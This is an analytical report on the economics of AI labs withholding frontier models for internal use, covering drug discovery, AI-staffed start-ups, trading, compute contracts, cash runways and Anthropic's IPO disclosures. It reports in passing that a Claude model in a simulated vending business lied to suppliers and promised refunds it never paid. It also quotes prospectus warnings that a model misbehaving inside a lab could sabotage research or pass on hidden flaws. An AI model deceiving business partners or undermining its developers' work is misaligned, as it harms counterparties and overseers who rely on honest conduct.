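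Reducing drug failures could be worth more than speeding up the work. Narasimhan thinks better safety predictions could double a drug's chance of success, from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. A lab with ten independent candidates would then have an 83% chance of at least one success, compared with 57% now. But the forecast comes from one executive, and nobody can check it until many AI-designed drugs have been through trials.

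Drugs do have one big advantage for a lab with a short lead. The lab can patent a molecule it designed during those six months, and the patent lasts 20 years from filing. Rivals with equally good models could not sell the same drug during that time. The limit on a drug business is therefore the cash runway *R*, not the lead *L*.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, a drug designer owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, comes closest to showing how a private model earns money in another industry. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, launched it as a spin-off in November 2021, and it has privileged use of DeepMind's work. The two companies developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. Academics may use the model, but DeepMind bars outsiders from using it commercially.

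Isomorphic has since built a private successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). It also estimates how tightly a compound will bind to its target, which helps chemists decide what to make and test. Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in one benchmark. No independent group has replicated the results, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*.

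The drug maker Eli Lilly signed Isomorphic's first partnership in January 2024, 26 months after Isomorphic's launch. Lilly paid $45m upfront and agreed to pay up to $1.7bn if the work meets set targets. Novartis also signed that month, and Johnson & Johnson followed in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. Isomorphic has published no profit figures, and no patient had taken any of its drugs when it raised money in May 2026. The company had hoped for trials by the end of 2025 but moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026). In its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described its first trials as yet to come.

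So a company with exceptional models and a wealthy parent has needed about five years to get close to its first human trial. Some of that time went into building the engine, and later drugs should come faster, but the company's pace so far is still a reason to doubt the shorter times in the table above.

Investors are willing to wait for returns from Isomorphic, which raised $600m in March 2025, $2.1bn in May 2026 and $5bn in November 2026, a total of $7.7bn according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). This money funds the work but is not profit from the model. Isomorphic's contracts are more informative, because they show that even with models its competitors can't use, it shares its work with large drug companies, which already have the trial organisations and sales forces it lacks.

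### Buying a company

A lab can avoid some of the work of setting up a business by buying one. In April 2026, *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal* (Newcomer, 2026) reported, based on an investor's letter, that Anthropic had bought Coefficient Bio for just over $400m in shares. Coefficient was about eight months old and worked on AI models for biology. *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it had fewer than ten staff, mostly former researchers at the drug company Genentech. Anthropic therefore paid more than $40m per person for expertise. It has reported no earnings from the purchase. The price was about 0.1% of Anthropic's valuation at the time, and because Anthropic paid in shares, the deal did not shorten its cash runway.

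Three months later Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, whose founder, Cody Tranbarger, was the only full-time employee. Mithril was developing antibodies for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, and these are now Anthropic's own first drug programmes. Tranbarger took one treatment from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months, but Anthropic expects human trials no earlier than late 2028. That implies roughly four years from idea to first patient.

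The mouse result is preliminary. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that seven treated mice had almost twice the grip strength of four untreated ones. But the researchers did not assign the mice to groups at random. They tested the treated mice four to five months after the untreated ones, and the colony moved in between. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the work.

Anthropic does not seem to expect much money from drugs soon. It plans to work on diseases that other companies consider unprofitable, focus on the early stages before human trials, and use the experience to build better tools for the drug industry. It has also set up a laboratory near San Francisco for physical experiments, according to The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The drug work looks more like research for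 a product that Anthropic sells than an internal use that could replace sales.

A lab that wants cash immediately could buy a profitable company. Suppose the example lab pays $10bn for a firm that processes insurance claims and earns $500m a year. The firm's claims staff cost $2bn a year, and the lab's model cuts that by 30%, or $600m. Profit more than doubles to $1.1bn a year, and the lab recovers the purchase price in about nine years. But once rival claims firms can buy similar models, insurers will demand lower fees, and much of the $600m will go to them. Six months of savings would total only $300m.

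### Start-ups with models as employees

In August 2025 the blogger Bayesian Investor proposed a much larger version of this idea. Start-up incubators fund and advise new companies in return for a stake, and the number of good founders limits how many they can back. An AI lab could instead create the companies itself and use its best models as their managers and staff. Opening another company would mostly take more compute to run more copies of the model. The blogger expects companies run mostly by AI to start beating human-run ones in many industries between 2028 and 2033.

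The blogger sees several reasons to run start-ups this way instead of selling them AI services. Only trusted employees would use the newest model, so the lab would need less safety testing before using it. Competitors would find the model harder to copy. The lab would also keep the share of a start-up's value that now goes to venture capitalists for picking good founders.

The forecast is for one to ten successful start-ups a year per leading lab, each worth between $1bn and $100bn, for a total of $1bn to $1tn a year. A lab that had invested $1tn in data centres would therefore earn a return of between about 0.1% a year, which would be disastrous, and about 100%. Similar models might also produce similar ideas, leading several labs to create the same company and compete away the profit. The blogger expects labs to pursue other business plans with their less advanced models, so this is a case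 for withholding only the most advanced ones.

To turn a start-up's valuation into cash, the lab would have to sell its stake or wait for dividends. The proposal doesn't address how the lab could sell a company staffed by its private model. The buyer would need the model to keep the company running, so the lab would have to either go back to selling access or hand over a company with no staff. Start-ups that had already turned the model's work into something durable, such as a patent or finished software, would be much easier to sell.

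AI models have managed businesses only in small trials. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800, partly because staff talked Claude into discounts. Later that year, newer Claude models largely stopped the weekly losses, although staff could still talk them into bad deals.

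Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending-machine business. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year, partly by lying to suppliers and promising refunds it did not pay, for which a real owner would be liable.

Mithril is a more demanding example because the work was real, although a person was always in charge. Claude helped to manage 11 outside laboratories. In one week it summarised a 341-page production report in under eight minutes and, after a team member rejected its recommendation, revised an experimental plan in four minutes. The team also examined six of Claude's errors, at least three of which had reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. Two of those went unnoticed for more than four days. Claude did much of the work of a larger staff, but the mistakes suggest that a company would have trouble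 if nobody checked Claude's work.

### A share of customers' discoveries

A lab could leave the business to its customers and take a share of what they earn. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the firm expected licensing, intellectual property agreements and payment by results to develop in fields such as drug discovery. Unlike token pricing, this would let a lab charge more where customers earn more from its model, and the lab would need no factories or licences of its own.

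Isomorphic's contract with Lilly has similar terms. Lilly paid $45m upfront, about 2.6% of what it might eventually pay. The rest depends on results that could take years.

Suppose 100 of the example lab's customers each develop one drug and agree to pay the lab 2% of its sales. If 8% of the drugs succeed and each sells for $1bn a year, the lab gets $160m a year, starting in about a decade. Doubling the success rate would bring that to $320m, still under 1% of what the lab now earns from selling access.

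The lab would also have trouble getting customers to agree to give it a share of the proceeds. A drug company may use several models along with its own scientists, and it could reasonably deny that any one model made the discovery. It could also choose a rival lab that charges only for tokens. A lab can insist on a share only while its model is clearly better, or if it does a large part of the research itself, as Isomorphic does.

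### Competing with customers

Anthropic's drug work puts the company in the same business as some of its customers. Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie use Claude, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* (2026). EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that drug companies may come to see Anthropic as a competitor. They have reason to worry, because using Claude can mean entering unpublished research into it.

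The cost could be large compared with the gain. Suppose drug companies provide 3% of the example lab's sales, or $1.2bn a year, and the lab loses half of those sales when it starts developing drugs. The loss would total $4.8bn over the eight years before its first drug reaches the market. Anthropic has reduced this risk by choosing rare and neglected diseases, but that choice also reduces what it could earn.

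Supporters of private use reply that labs already compete with their customers and partners. Cursor kept buying Claude while Claude Code took some of Cursor's market. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic in AI but also invest in it, supply its compute and sell its models. They handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

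The reply is only partly convincing. Amazon and Google profit whenever Anthropic sells more, whereas a drug company gains nothing from a competing drug. But Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to compute. Cursor had a good reason to stay because it could still buy the best models, and a lab that kept its best model for its own products would remove that reason.

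Customers can also switch quickly. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so the customers with the most valuable work seem to have stayed, perhaps for the newest models. TechCentral.ie, citing the prospectus, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Not all customers would leave if a lab withheld new models for six months, but they clearly want them.

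### What the example lab would earn

Suppose the example lab keeps its best model for its own businesses and continues to sell older models. It builds a software product in three months. The product's sales grow as fast as Claude Code's did in its first year, then double each year. The lab keeps 66 cents of each dollar of sales after costs, as Anthropic does, but half of the sales come from customers who would otherwise have used its API.

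The lab's drug subsidiary costs $200m in the first year and $500m in the third, when two partners each pay $45m up front. The lab also creates 40 start-ups with 100 AI workers each. Each worker uses $600 of AI a day, about as much as the median OpenAI researcher. At the prices customers pay, the workers' usage costs $600m a year in total. In the third year the lab sells two of the start-ups for $1bn each. Ten customers that have agreed to share their discoveries also pay $10m each that year, when a drug enters trials.

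| Business | First-year cash | Third-year cash |
|---|---|---|
| Software product | $0.2bn | $2.0bn |
| Drug subsidiary | −$0.2bn | −$0.4bn |
| Start-ups staffed by models | −$0.6bn | $1.4bn |
| Share of customers' discoveries | $0 | $0.1bn |
| **Total** | **−$0.6bn** | **$3.1bn** |

Buying the claims firm as well would bring the first-year total to about −$9.8bn, including half a year of savings. The purchase would add about $0.8bn in the third year if half of the savings remained after competition.

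The third-year total of $3.1bn is well short of the $8bn a year the lab gives up by never selling its newest model, and less than a twentieth of the $70bn it needs that year to break even. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the software product, whose customers still pay to use the model. The drug and start-up businesses, which use the model only inside the lab's own companies, bring in $1.0bn.

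The start-ups are the most uncertain part. If the lab also sold one for $10bn in the third year, well within the blogger's range, that year's total would be $13.1bn, more than the $8bn it gave up that year. But over the three years the lab would have given up $24bn, while its businesses would have brought in about $14bn, assuming the second year's cash was midway between the first and third years' figures in the table.

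## Paying for compute without sales

A lab that stopped selling would have to pay for its compute out of savings until its private uses earned enough. The example lab's costs are $30bn this year, $50bn next year and $70bn the year after. Its $100bn in savings would fall to $70bn after one year and $20bn after two, and the last $20bn would cover a little over three months of the third year. Its cash runway *R* is therefore about 27 months. Interest at 4% would add about one month.

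The lab's cash would last much longer than its six-month lead, so money isn't the first limit. The lab could sell nothing for six months, spend $15bn and still have $85bn. But supporters of private use expect research to lengthen the lead, and savings matter more the longer the lab stays private. On the generous estimate that research runs 1.78 times as fast, after a year without sales the lab would have a 15.3-month lead and enough cash for another 15.4 months. If it stayed private for longer than a year, its cash would run out before its lead did.

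### What private income adds

Faster research brings in no cash. Trading might bring in $7.5bn a year after costs if the lab's forecasts were as good as the trading estimate assumed and stayed that good for three years. The drug subsidiary and the start-ups together lose $0.8bn in the first year, then earn about $0.1bn in the second and $1.0bn in the third. The lab's software product and its share of customers' discoveries don't count here, because both need customers who use the model.

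| Private income | Cash after one year | Cash after two years | Money runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70bn | $20bn | 27 months |
| Drugs and start-ups | $69bn | $19bn | 27 months |
| Trading | $78bn | $35bn | 31 months |
| Trading, drugs and start-ups | $77bn | $34bn | 31 months |
| Trading on Jane Street's scale | $88bn | $55bn | 37 months |

The last line is for a lab that matches Jane Street's 2025 revenue every year and keeps 44% of it as profit, as Citadel Securities did. Only that lab would survive the third year, with $2.5bn left. The drug and start-up figures include $0.6bn a year for the start-ups' use of the model, charged at customers' prices. A lab without customers would not actually pay this, but removing it makes the money last only about a week longer. Selling a start-up for $10bn early in the third year would add two months.

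Trading also needs capital that the lab can't spend on chips. If the example lab set aside $20bn, a little less than Citadel Securities has, the rest of its cash would run out after about 27 months, the same as it would without any trading income. The lab could then continue for a few more months only by closing the trading arm and spending its capital.

The lab needs $50bn of private income on top of its savings to last three years. After that, it has no savings left and needs $70bn a year even if its compute bill stops growing.

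The lab would also have to start selling again well before its money ran out, because customers take time to come back. Suppose its sales climb steadily from zero to $40bn a year over the 12 months after it resumes selling. If it resumes after one year, it ends the third year with $10bn, but if it waits two years, its remaining $20bn lasts less than four months. The example lab can afford about a year of full internal use, and it then needs its sales to grow soon afterwards to cover the larger compute bill.

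### Selling older models in the meantime

Partial holding back and delayed release are far easier to pay for. The table shows the cash the lab has left under each plan, assuming sales of its existing models stay at $40bn a year and selling the newest model adds the $8bn premium.

| Plan | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell every model at once | $118bn | $116bn | $94bn |
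| Delay one model by six months, no private income | $114bn | $112bn | $90bn |
| Delay one model by six months and trade with it | $118bn | $116bn | $94bn |
| Always hold back the best model, no private income | $110bn | $100bn | $70bn |
| Always hold back the best model, with trading and new businesses | $117bn | $116bn | $96bn |
| The same, but a quarter of sales are lost | $107bn | $96bn | $66bn |

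The lab stays solvent for three years under all of these plans. A six-month delay costs $4bn, and six months of trading at the estimated rate would recover $3.75bn of that. A lab that always holds back its best model ends up $2bn ahead of one that sells everything, provided that trading works from the first day, the new businesses do as well as estimated earlier, and no customers leave.

A firm with a few very large customers could realistically lose a quarter of its sales. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers brought in about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Meta, one of the largest, already wants to use Claude less, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

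Assuming flat sales also favours holding back. If sales doubled every year, a premium of a fifth would be worth $8bn, $16bn and $32bn in successive years, and private uses would have to grow just as fast to replace the premium. Trading profits probably couldn't grow that fast, because they depend on how much other people trade.

### What Anthropic owes

Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments have risen with each disclosure, but they don't all measure the same thing. A draft prospectus in September gave at least $518bn with six partners. When the public version came out in October, Muppidi and Hirsch added up contracts worth as much as $807bn, but The Indian Express describes some of these as conditional, so Anthropic could end up paying less. The November version gives Anthropic's own total of $895.4bn. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026),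 this leaves out a further $125bn to $150bn that the company plans to spend on Google's chips and more than $20bn with the chip maker AMD, because those deals have no fixed dollar amounts.

For a lab that wants to stop selling, the exit terms of its compute deals matter more than their total size. Tom's Hardware lists the terms for each deal, and Rijo gives the newer figure for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave? |
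|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | About $121.3bn | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX's AI arm | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches it, or for capacity not delivered |
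| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

The SpaceX deal, about a fifth of the $644bn in the table, is the only large one that Anthropic can drop at will. That fits the draft prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports that about 80% of the spending in it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

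Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103bn a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. SpaceX accounts for about $37bn of that, at $3.1bn a month. If Anthropic gave notice to SpaceX, it would still owe the other four suppliers about $66bn a year.

Anthropic has a great deal of cash. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that it had raised $141bn and still held $131bn, so it had used only about $10bn on net since its founding in 2021. Press accounts of the filing support the second figure, giving about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of both June and September, but only Mowshowitz gives the $141bn figure. According to Understanding AI, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves among non-bank companies at the end of June.

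The November listing raised less for Anthropic than the headline sum because existing shareholders sold some of the shares and kept the proceeds. The company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares at $83, raising $79.4bn before fees (Anthropic, 2026). With the $26bn private sale, it would have about $237bn.

If Anthropic then stopped selling, it would pay $69.8bn on its commitments in the first year. Suppose it paid the full $103bn a year after that, and its other costs fell to $10bn a year without partner fees and marketing. Its money would last about 29 months, or about three years if it dropped the SpaceX deal. This estimate is rough because payments will build up gradually and it leaves out the smaller deals. Still, Anthropic's money would last about as long as the example lab's, even though Anthropic has more than twice as much cash.

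### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI would run out much sooner. It expects to use $45bn of cash in 2026 and $40bn in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information based on unnamed people who know the firm's finances. The 2026 figure is about 80% above an earlier forecast. In September, OpenAI forecast that it would use $278bn between 2026 and 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*.

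These sums are what OpenAI loses after collecting its revenue. Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) puts expected revenue for 2026 at $35bn, which implies that the firm pays out about $80bn. For 2027 it expects $105bn of revenue, which implies payments of about $145bn. OpenAI had a little over $100bn in hand at the end of September 2026. At the 2027 rate of spending, $100bn would last about eight months without sales, or about a year if a third of the spending stopped when the sales did.

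OpenAI loses money even while selling its best models, and it is struggling to complete a $20bn fundraising round. A lab in that position could justify withholding a model from sale for a few months only if internal use of the model earned cash almost immediately.

### Why contracts tie a lab to its customers

Suppliers ask for long commitments because they have to build data centres and buy chips before anyone can use them. A lab therefore agrees years ahead to pay for capacity, usually before it knows how much its customers will want. A lab that signs for capacity because it expects future sales still has to pay if it later decides not to sell.

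Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110bn by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. If it had used only $70bn worth of computing by then, it would still owe Amazon the other $40bn. The Google contract has a similar minimum-spend clause. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude leases, rose from about $55bn at the end of 2025 to about $314bn by the end of September 2026, so leaving the market has become much more expensive.

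Losing sales could also put the supply of compute at risk, because lenders to a data centre want its main tenant to have an income. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers rely on outside lenders and may deliver capacity late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all if they can no longer borrow. Amazon has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15bn, in stages that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic reaches.

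A lab that planned on private use from the beginning could choose to sign only short compute contracts, but it would pay more for the flexibility. If short-term compute cost the example lab 50% more, its $100bn would last 22 months instead of 27.

### Three ways out

A lab with more compute than it can pay for could rent some of it to others. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, already rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. Suppose the example lab stopped selling and rented out the half of its compute that used to serve customers, earning 80 cents for each dollar that compute costs. Its money would last almost three years, but it would have no extra compute for research, which was the main benefit of not selling. It would also earn 80 cents from chips that used to bring in $4 from customers.

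The rental price could also fall further, because a lab would be most likely to need tenants when other labs were also cutting back. In early December 2026, the page for The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) carried a headline for another Information report, about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

Moving compute from research to customers works better if the lab still has customers. Anthropic has a shared pool of compute and unmet demand, so it could presumably serve more people within weeks. If the example lab moved $2bn of compute out of research and earned only $1.50 per dollar of compute, the rate its lowest-paying customers pay, it would bring in another $3bn a year. A lab that had closed its API would first have to find customers.

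The last option is to shrink. If its contracts allowed it, the example lab could hold its compute bill at $20bn a year, and its savings would last 40 months with no income or 53 months with trading income. Its research would fall behind that of a lab that had sales and a growing budget. Shrinking also wouldn't make the lab self-supporting, because its estimated annual trading profit of $7.5bn wouldn't cover even its $10bn in annual non-compute costs.

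### Which owners could afford it

So far the lab has had to live on its own money. Some labs belong to an owner with another source of income.

| Owner | Who would pay the $30bn to $70bn a year | Is full internal use affordable? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent lab | The lab, from savings | For about a year, if it then sells again |
| Large company with other profits | The parent, from its other businesses | Yes, while those profits last |
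| Trading firm | The firm, from trading profits | Only for a much smaller lab |
| State | Taxpayers and lenders | Yes, if the government wants it enough |

Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising. Suppose a similar parent company sells $300bn of advertising a year and makes $100bn in profit before paying for its AI lab. It could pay the example lab's costs for all three years and still have $30bn of profit left in the third. It could also use the model to improve products that already have users and advertisers, so it would not need to build a business first.

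A parent that can afford private use may still earn more by selling access. To replace $40bn of sales, the model would have to raise the parent's profit by $40bn, or about 13% of its advertising sales. The parent could also do both, by withholding the model from competitors in advertising and selling access to everyone else.

A firm could also save money by replacing other firms' models with its own. Anthropic's five largest customers spent an average of about $1.7bn each over nine months. If Meta spent at that rate and switched entirely to its own models, it would save a little over $2bn a year, a small part of what a frontier lab costs.

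Firms that own chips also have to count what others would pay for them. Anthropic has promised Google about $121.3bn over roughly seven years, or nearly $17bn a year, and could pay SpaceX about $37bn a year. Google and SpaceX both have AI labs that could have used those chips. SpaceX evidently expected to earn more, at least for now, by renting its chips to a competitor than by using them itself. Either side can end the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice after the first months, so SpaceX could take the chips back if using them internally became more valuable.

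An established trading firm could start using a private model sooner than any other owner. But Citadel Securities' profit of about $5.4bn in 2025 would pay for less than a fifth of the example lab's first year. A firm of that size could fund a lab costing perhaps $2bn a year, and it would recover that cost if the model raised trading profits by the same amount. It is doubtful whether such a small lab could stay ahead of competitors that spend $10bn on compute in a single quarter, although DeepSeek has done very well with High-Flyer's funding.

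A state could pay for longer than any company. The example lab's $70bn in the third year is less than a tenth of annual US defence spending. A government might also want a private model for uses that earn no cash, such as intelligence or cyber defence. It could then afford full internal use without making a profit, but taxpayers would still give up the $40bn a year that the lab could have earned from customers.

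## What investors would accept and need to be told

An independent lab that stops selling access uses up its savings and eventually has to ask investors for more money. Sam Altman described what such a lab might offer them in the spring of 2019, when the journalist Connie Loizos asked him at a public event how OpenAI planned to make money. Altman said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no plans to, and that it had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, he said he really believed it.

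Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who recounts the exchange in a report for the AI Now Institute, thinks years of very low interest rates had made investors used to funding grand plans with no business behind them. That can only be part of the explanation, because he also writes that rates started rising in December 2015, more than three years before Altman spoke.

OpenAI did not rely on the promise for long. Microsoft invested $1bn in July 2019, and OpenAI said it would license some of its technology to cover its costs. It opened its API in June 2020. By late 2024 it had annualised revenue of $3.4bn and a valuation of $157bn. Merchant argues that OpenAI and its imitators put their business models together hurriedly to pay for compute and pacify investors. Altman's promise was enough to attract early backers, but it was never tested as a way to fund a lab that spends tens of billions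 of dollars a year.

### Firms with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence went further than OpenAI by planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced this plan when he co-founded the company in June 2024. According to press reports, it raised $1bn in its first funding round, in September 2024, at a valuation of $5bn, when it had about ten employees. It still had no sales in April 2025, when it reportedly raised another $2bn at a valuation of $32bn.

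Daniel Gross, a co-founder of the firm and its first chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025. When asked in a podcast interview that November how the firm would make money, Sutskever said that it was focusing on research and that the answer would reveal itself. But he also said he now thought it more important to release AI gradually, before it becomes extremely powerful. So even the best-known lab without a product may not keep its AI internal until it reaches superintelligence.

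Other founders have raised money in a similar way. Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2bn in July 2025 at a valuation of $12bn. It launched its first product, a tool for adapting open models, three months later. In June 2026 The Information reported that Recursive Superintelligence, which wants AI to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", had raised $650m. Inherent, which also works on AI that improves itself, had raised $50m, and Ricursive had raised $300m to create AI tools for designing chips.

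These firms show that some investors will fund research at a firm with no sales. But most young firms without a product have nothing worth selling yet, which is different from having the best model and refusing to sell it. The sums are also small for a frontier lab. Safe Superintelligence's $3bn and the $1bn that the three newer firms raised would together cover the example lab's costs for about seven weeks.

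### What each kind of investor learns

A lab that wants to keep a model secret has to consider how much it must reveal to raise money. American law requires very different disclosures depending on the investor, and loan contracts add their own requirements.

| Audience | Revenue and spending | Capability | Does the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few private backers | Whatever they negotiate, usually accounts and budgets | Whatever they ask to see, including the model itself | Usually only the sum raised |
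| Lenders | Regular accounts, forecasts, cash and other debts | Little, unless repayment depends on it | Only through leaks, or if the borrower is listed |
| Public shareholders | Audited annual accounts, quarterly results and large commitments | Serious risks, and enough to keep the firm's statements from misleading | Yes, at the same time as shareholders |

Private backers suit a secretive lab best. A firm that sells shares only to wealthy or professional investors doesn't have to give them a prospectus, but lying to them is still fraud. It normally files a short public notice of how much it raised, where it may decline to state its revenue. A few funds could sign confidentiality agreements and send their own experts to test the model. The main limit is the number of backers, because a US firm with 2,000 or more registered shareholders generally has to start reporting publicly. Staff who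 received shares as pay don't count toward the 2,000.

Lenders are less suitable because they don't share in any success. Suppose a lender wants to earn 5% on average and gets nothing back if the borrower fails. If the chance of repayment is 95%, it has to charge about 10.5% interest. If the lab can repay only by winning a race, and has a 20% chance of winning, the lender has to charge 425%. A one-year loan to the example lab would still be safe, since the lab would have $70bn left after a year without sales, but its money would run out after 27 months, before a three-year loan came due.

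Lenders worry even about a lab with sales if its customers can leave and its bills are fixed. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns investors that because its customers mostly pay by use, slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements. A lab with no customers would need some other income that lenders could predict, and trading profits vary too much to fill that role well.

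A listed firm can't tell its shareholders about a secret lead without also telling its rivals. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a listed US company that gives important information to selected investors must generally publish it, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. The rule doesn't require a firm to announce every unreleased model. But a listed lab would have to report its quarterly trading income, which would average about $1.9bn for the example lab. Rivals would then know that the lab was trading successfully, though not how.

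Confidential drafts also leak sometimes. Anthropic submitted its first draft prospectus to the SEC privately on 1 June 2026 and published a version on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Reuters saw the confidential draft and reported some of its contents in September. If the draft had described a secret model, rivals could have heard of it weeks before the public filing.

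### What it costs to raise money without sales

The example lab needs $50bn on top of its savings to last three years without sales. If investors gave it the whole sum, they would want a share of the firm, and the size of that share would depend on what they thought the firm was worth.

| Firm raising $50bn | Value before the money arrives | Share that investors get |
|---|---|---|
| Example lab with $40bn of sales, valued at 40 times sales | $1,600bn | 3% |
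| Example lab with $40bn of sales, valued at 10 times sales | $400bn | 11% |
| Example lab with no sales, valued at $150bn | $150bn | 25% |
| A firm valued like Safe Superintelligence in April 2025 | $32bn | 61% |

The first row uses Anthropic's ratio in November 2026, which the example lab could not expect unless its sales grew about as fast as Anthropic's. If it kept selling, it wouldn't need the $50bn. The table shows how much cheaper it is for a lab to raise money when it doesn't need it.

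In the third row, the firm is worth $200bn once it has the money. If investors want 25% a year, it has to be worth about $390bn on average three years later. If it has a one-in-five chance of winning the race for the best AI and is otherwise worthless, winning has to be worth about $1.95tn. If the firm had kept a business selling older models that would still be worth $150bn after a loss, winning would only have to be worth about $1.35tn. A losing firm with no sales would still be worth something, because other firms would pay for its staff and research, but staff can leave before a buyer arrives.

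Investors also have to believe that the lead exists. Drug developers raise money for years without sales, but their trials produce results that outsiders can examine. A secret lab would have to rely on tests that investors run themselves, or on an outside evaluator who has agreed to keep quiet. Even a good test score may not show that the model can earn money. Sales are better evidence, because thousands of customers have tried the model and decided to pay for it. For a lab that sells nothing, the best substitute would be audited trading profits, so it might have to make money from the model before it could use the model to raise money.

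### What Anthropic told shareholders

Anthropic's IPO filing is the first chance to see what a frontier lab tells the public about these choices. Anthropic tells shareholders that it uses its models to develop new ones. The models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warns that a model that behaved badly inside the company could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the next model's training. The company could also lose sight of its own operations as it relies more on Claude. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that flaws passed from one model to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate". A lab that stopped selling its models would still face all of these risks, without customers who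 might notice a fault.

Mowshowitz calls the self-improvement plan he sees in the prospectus "closing the loop", and he reads Anthropic as expecting to lose to its rivals without it. The passages that Nolan and CBS News quote support part of this reading, since they confirm that Anthropic's models already do some of the work of building their successors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* also reports a statement in the prospectus that Anthropic's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. But these passages come from warnings about risk, and none of them makes closing the loop a condition of survival, so that claim rests on Mowshowitz alone.

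Anthropic tells investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and may get this wrong. It delayed training for more than a month over security concerns while it strengthened its protection against theft of its models and other secrets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports a warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Anthropic therefore presents delay to investors as a loss it may accept for safety, which is quite different from a plan to profit from it. A spokesperson took a similar line when Axios reported in November that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the spokesperson said that Anthropic might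 "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Who could make Anthropic release a model

Shareholders could not vote to make Anthropic release or withhold anything. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and shares for business partners carry almost none. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

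Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. This gives them more legal freedom than directors of an ordinary company to withhold a model at a loss. Their legal position would be weaker if they withheld it to make money from trading, because they could defend that decision only on financial grounds.

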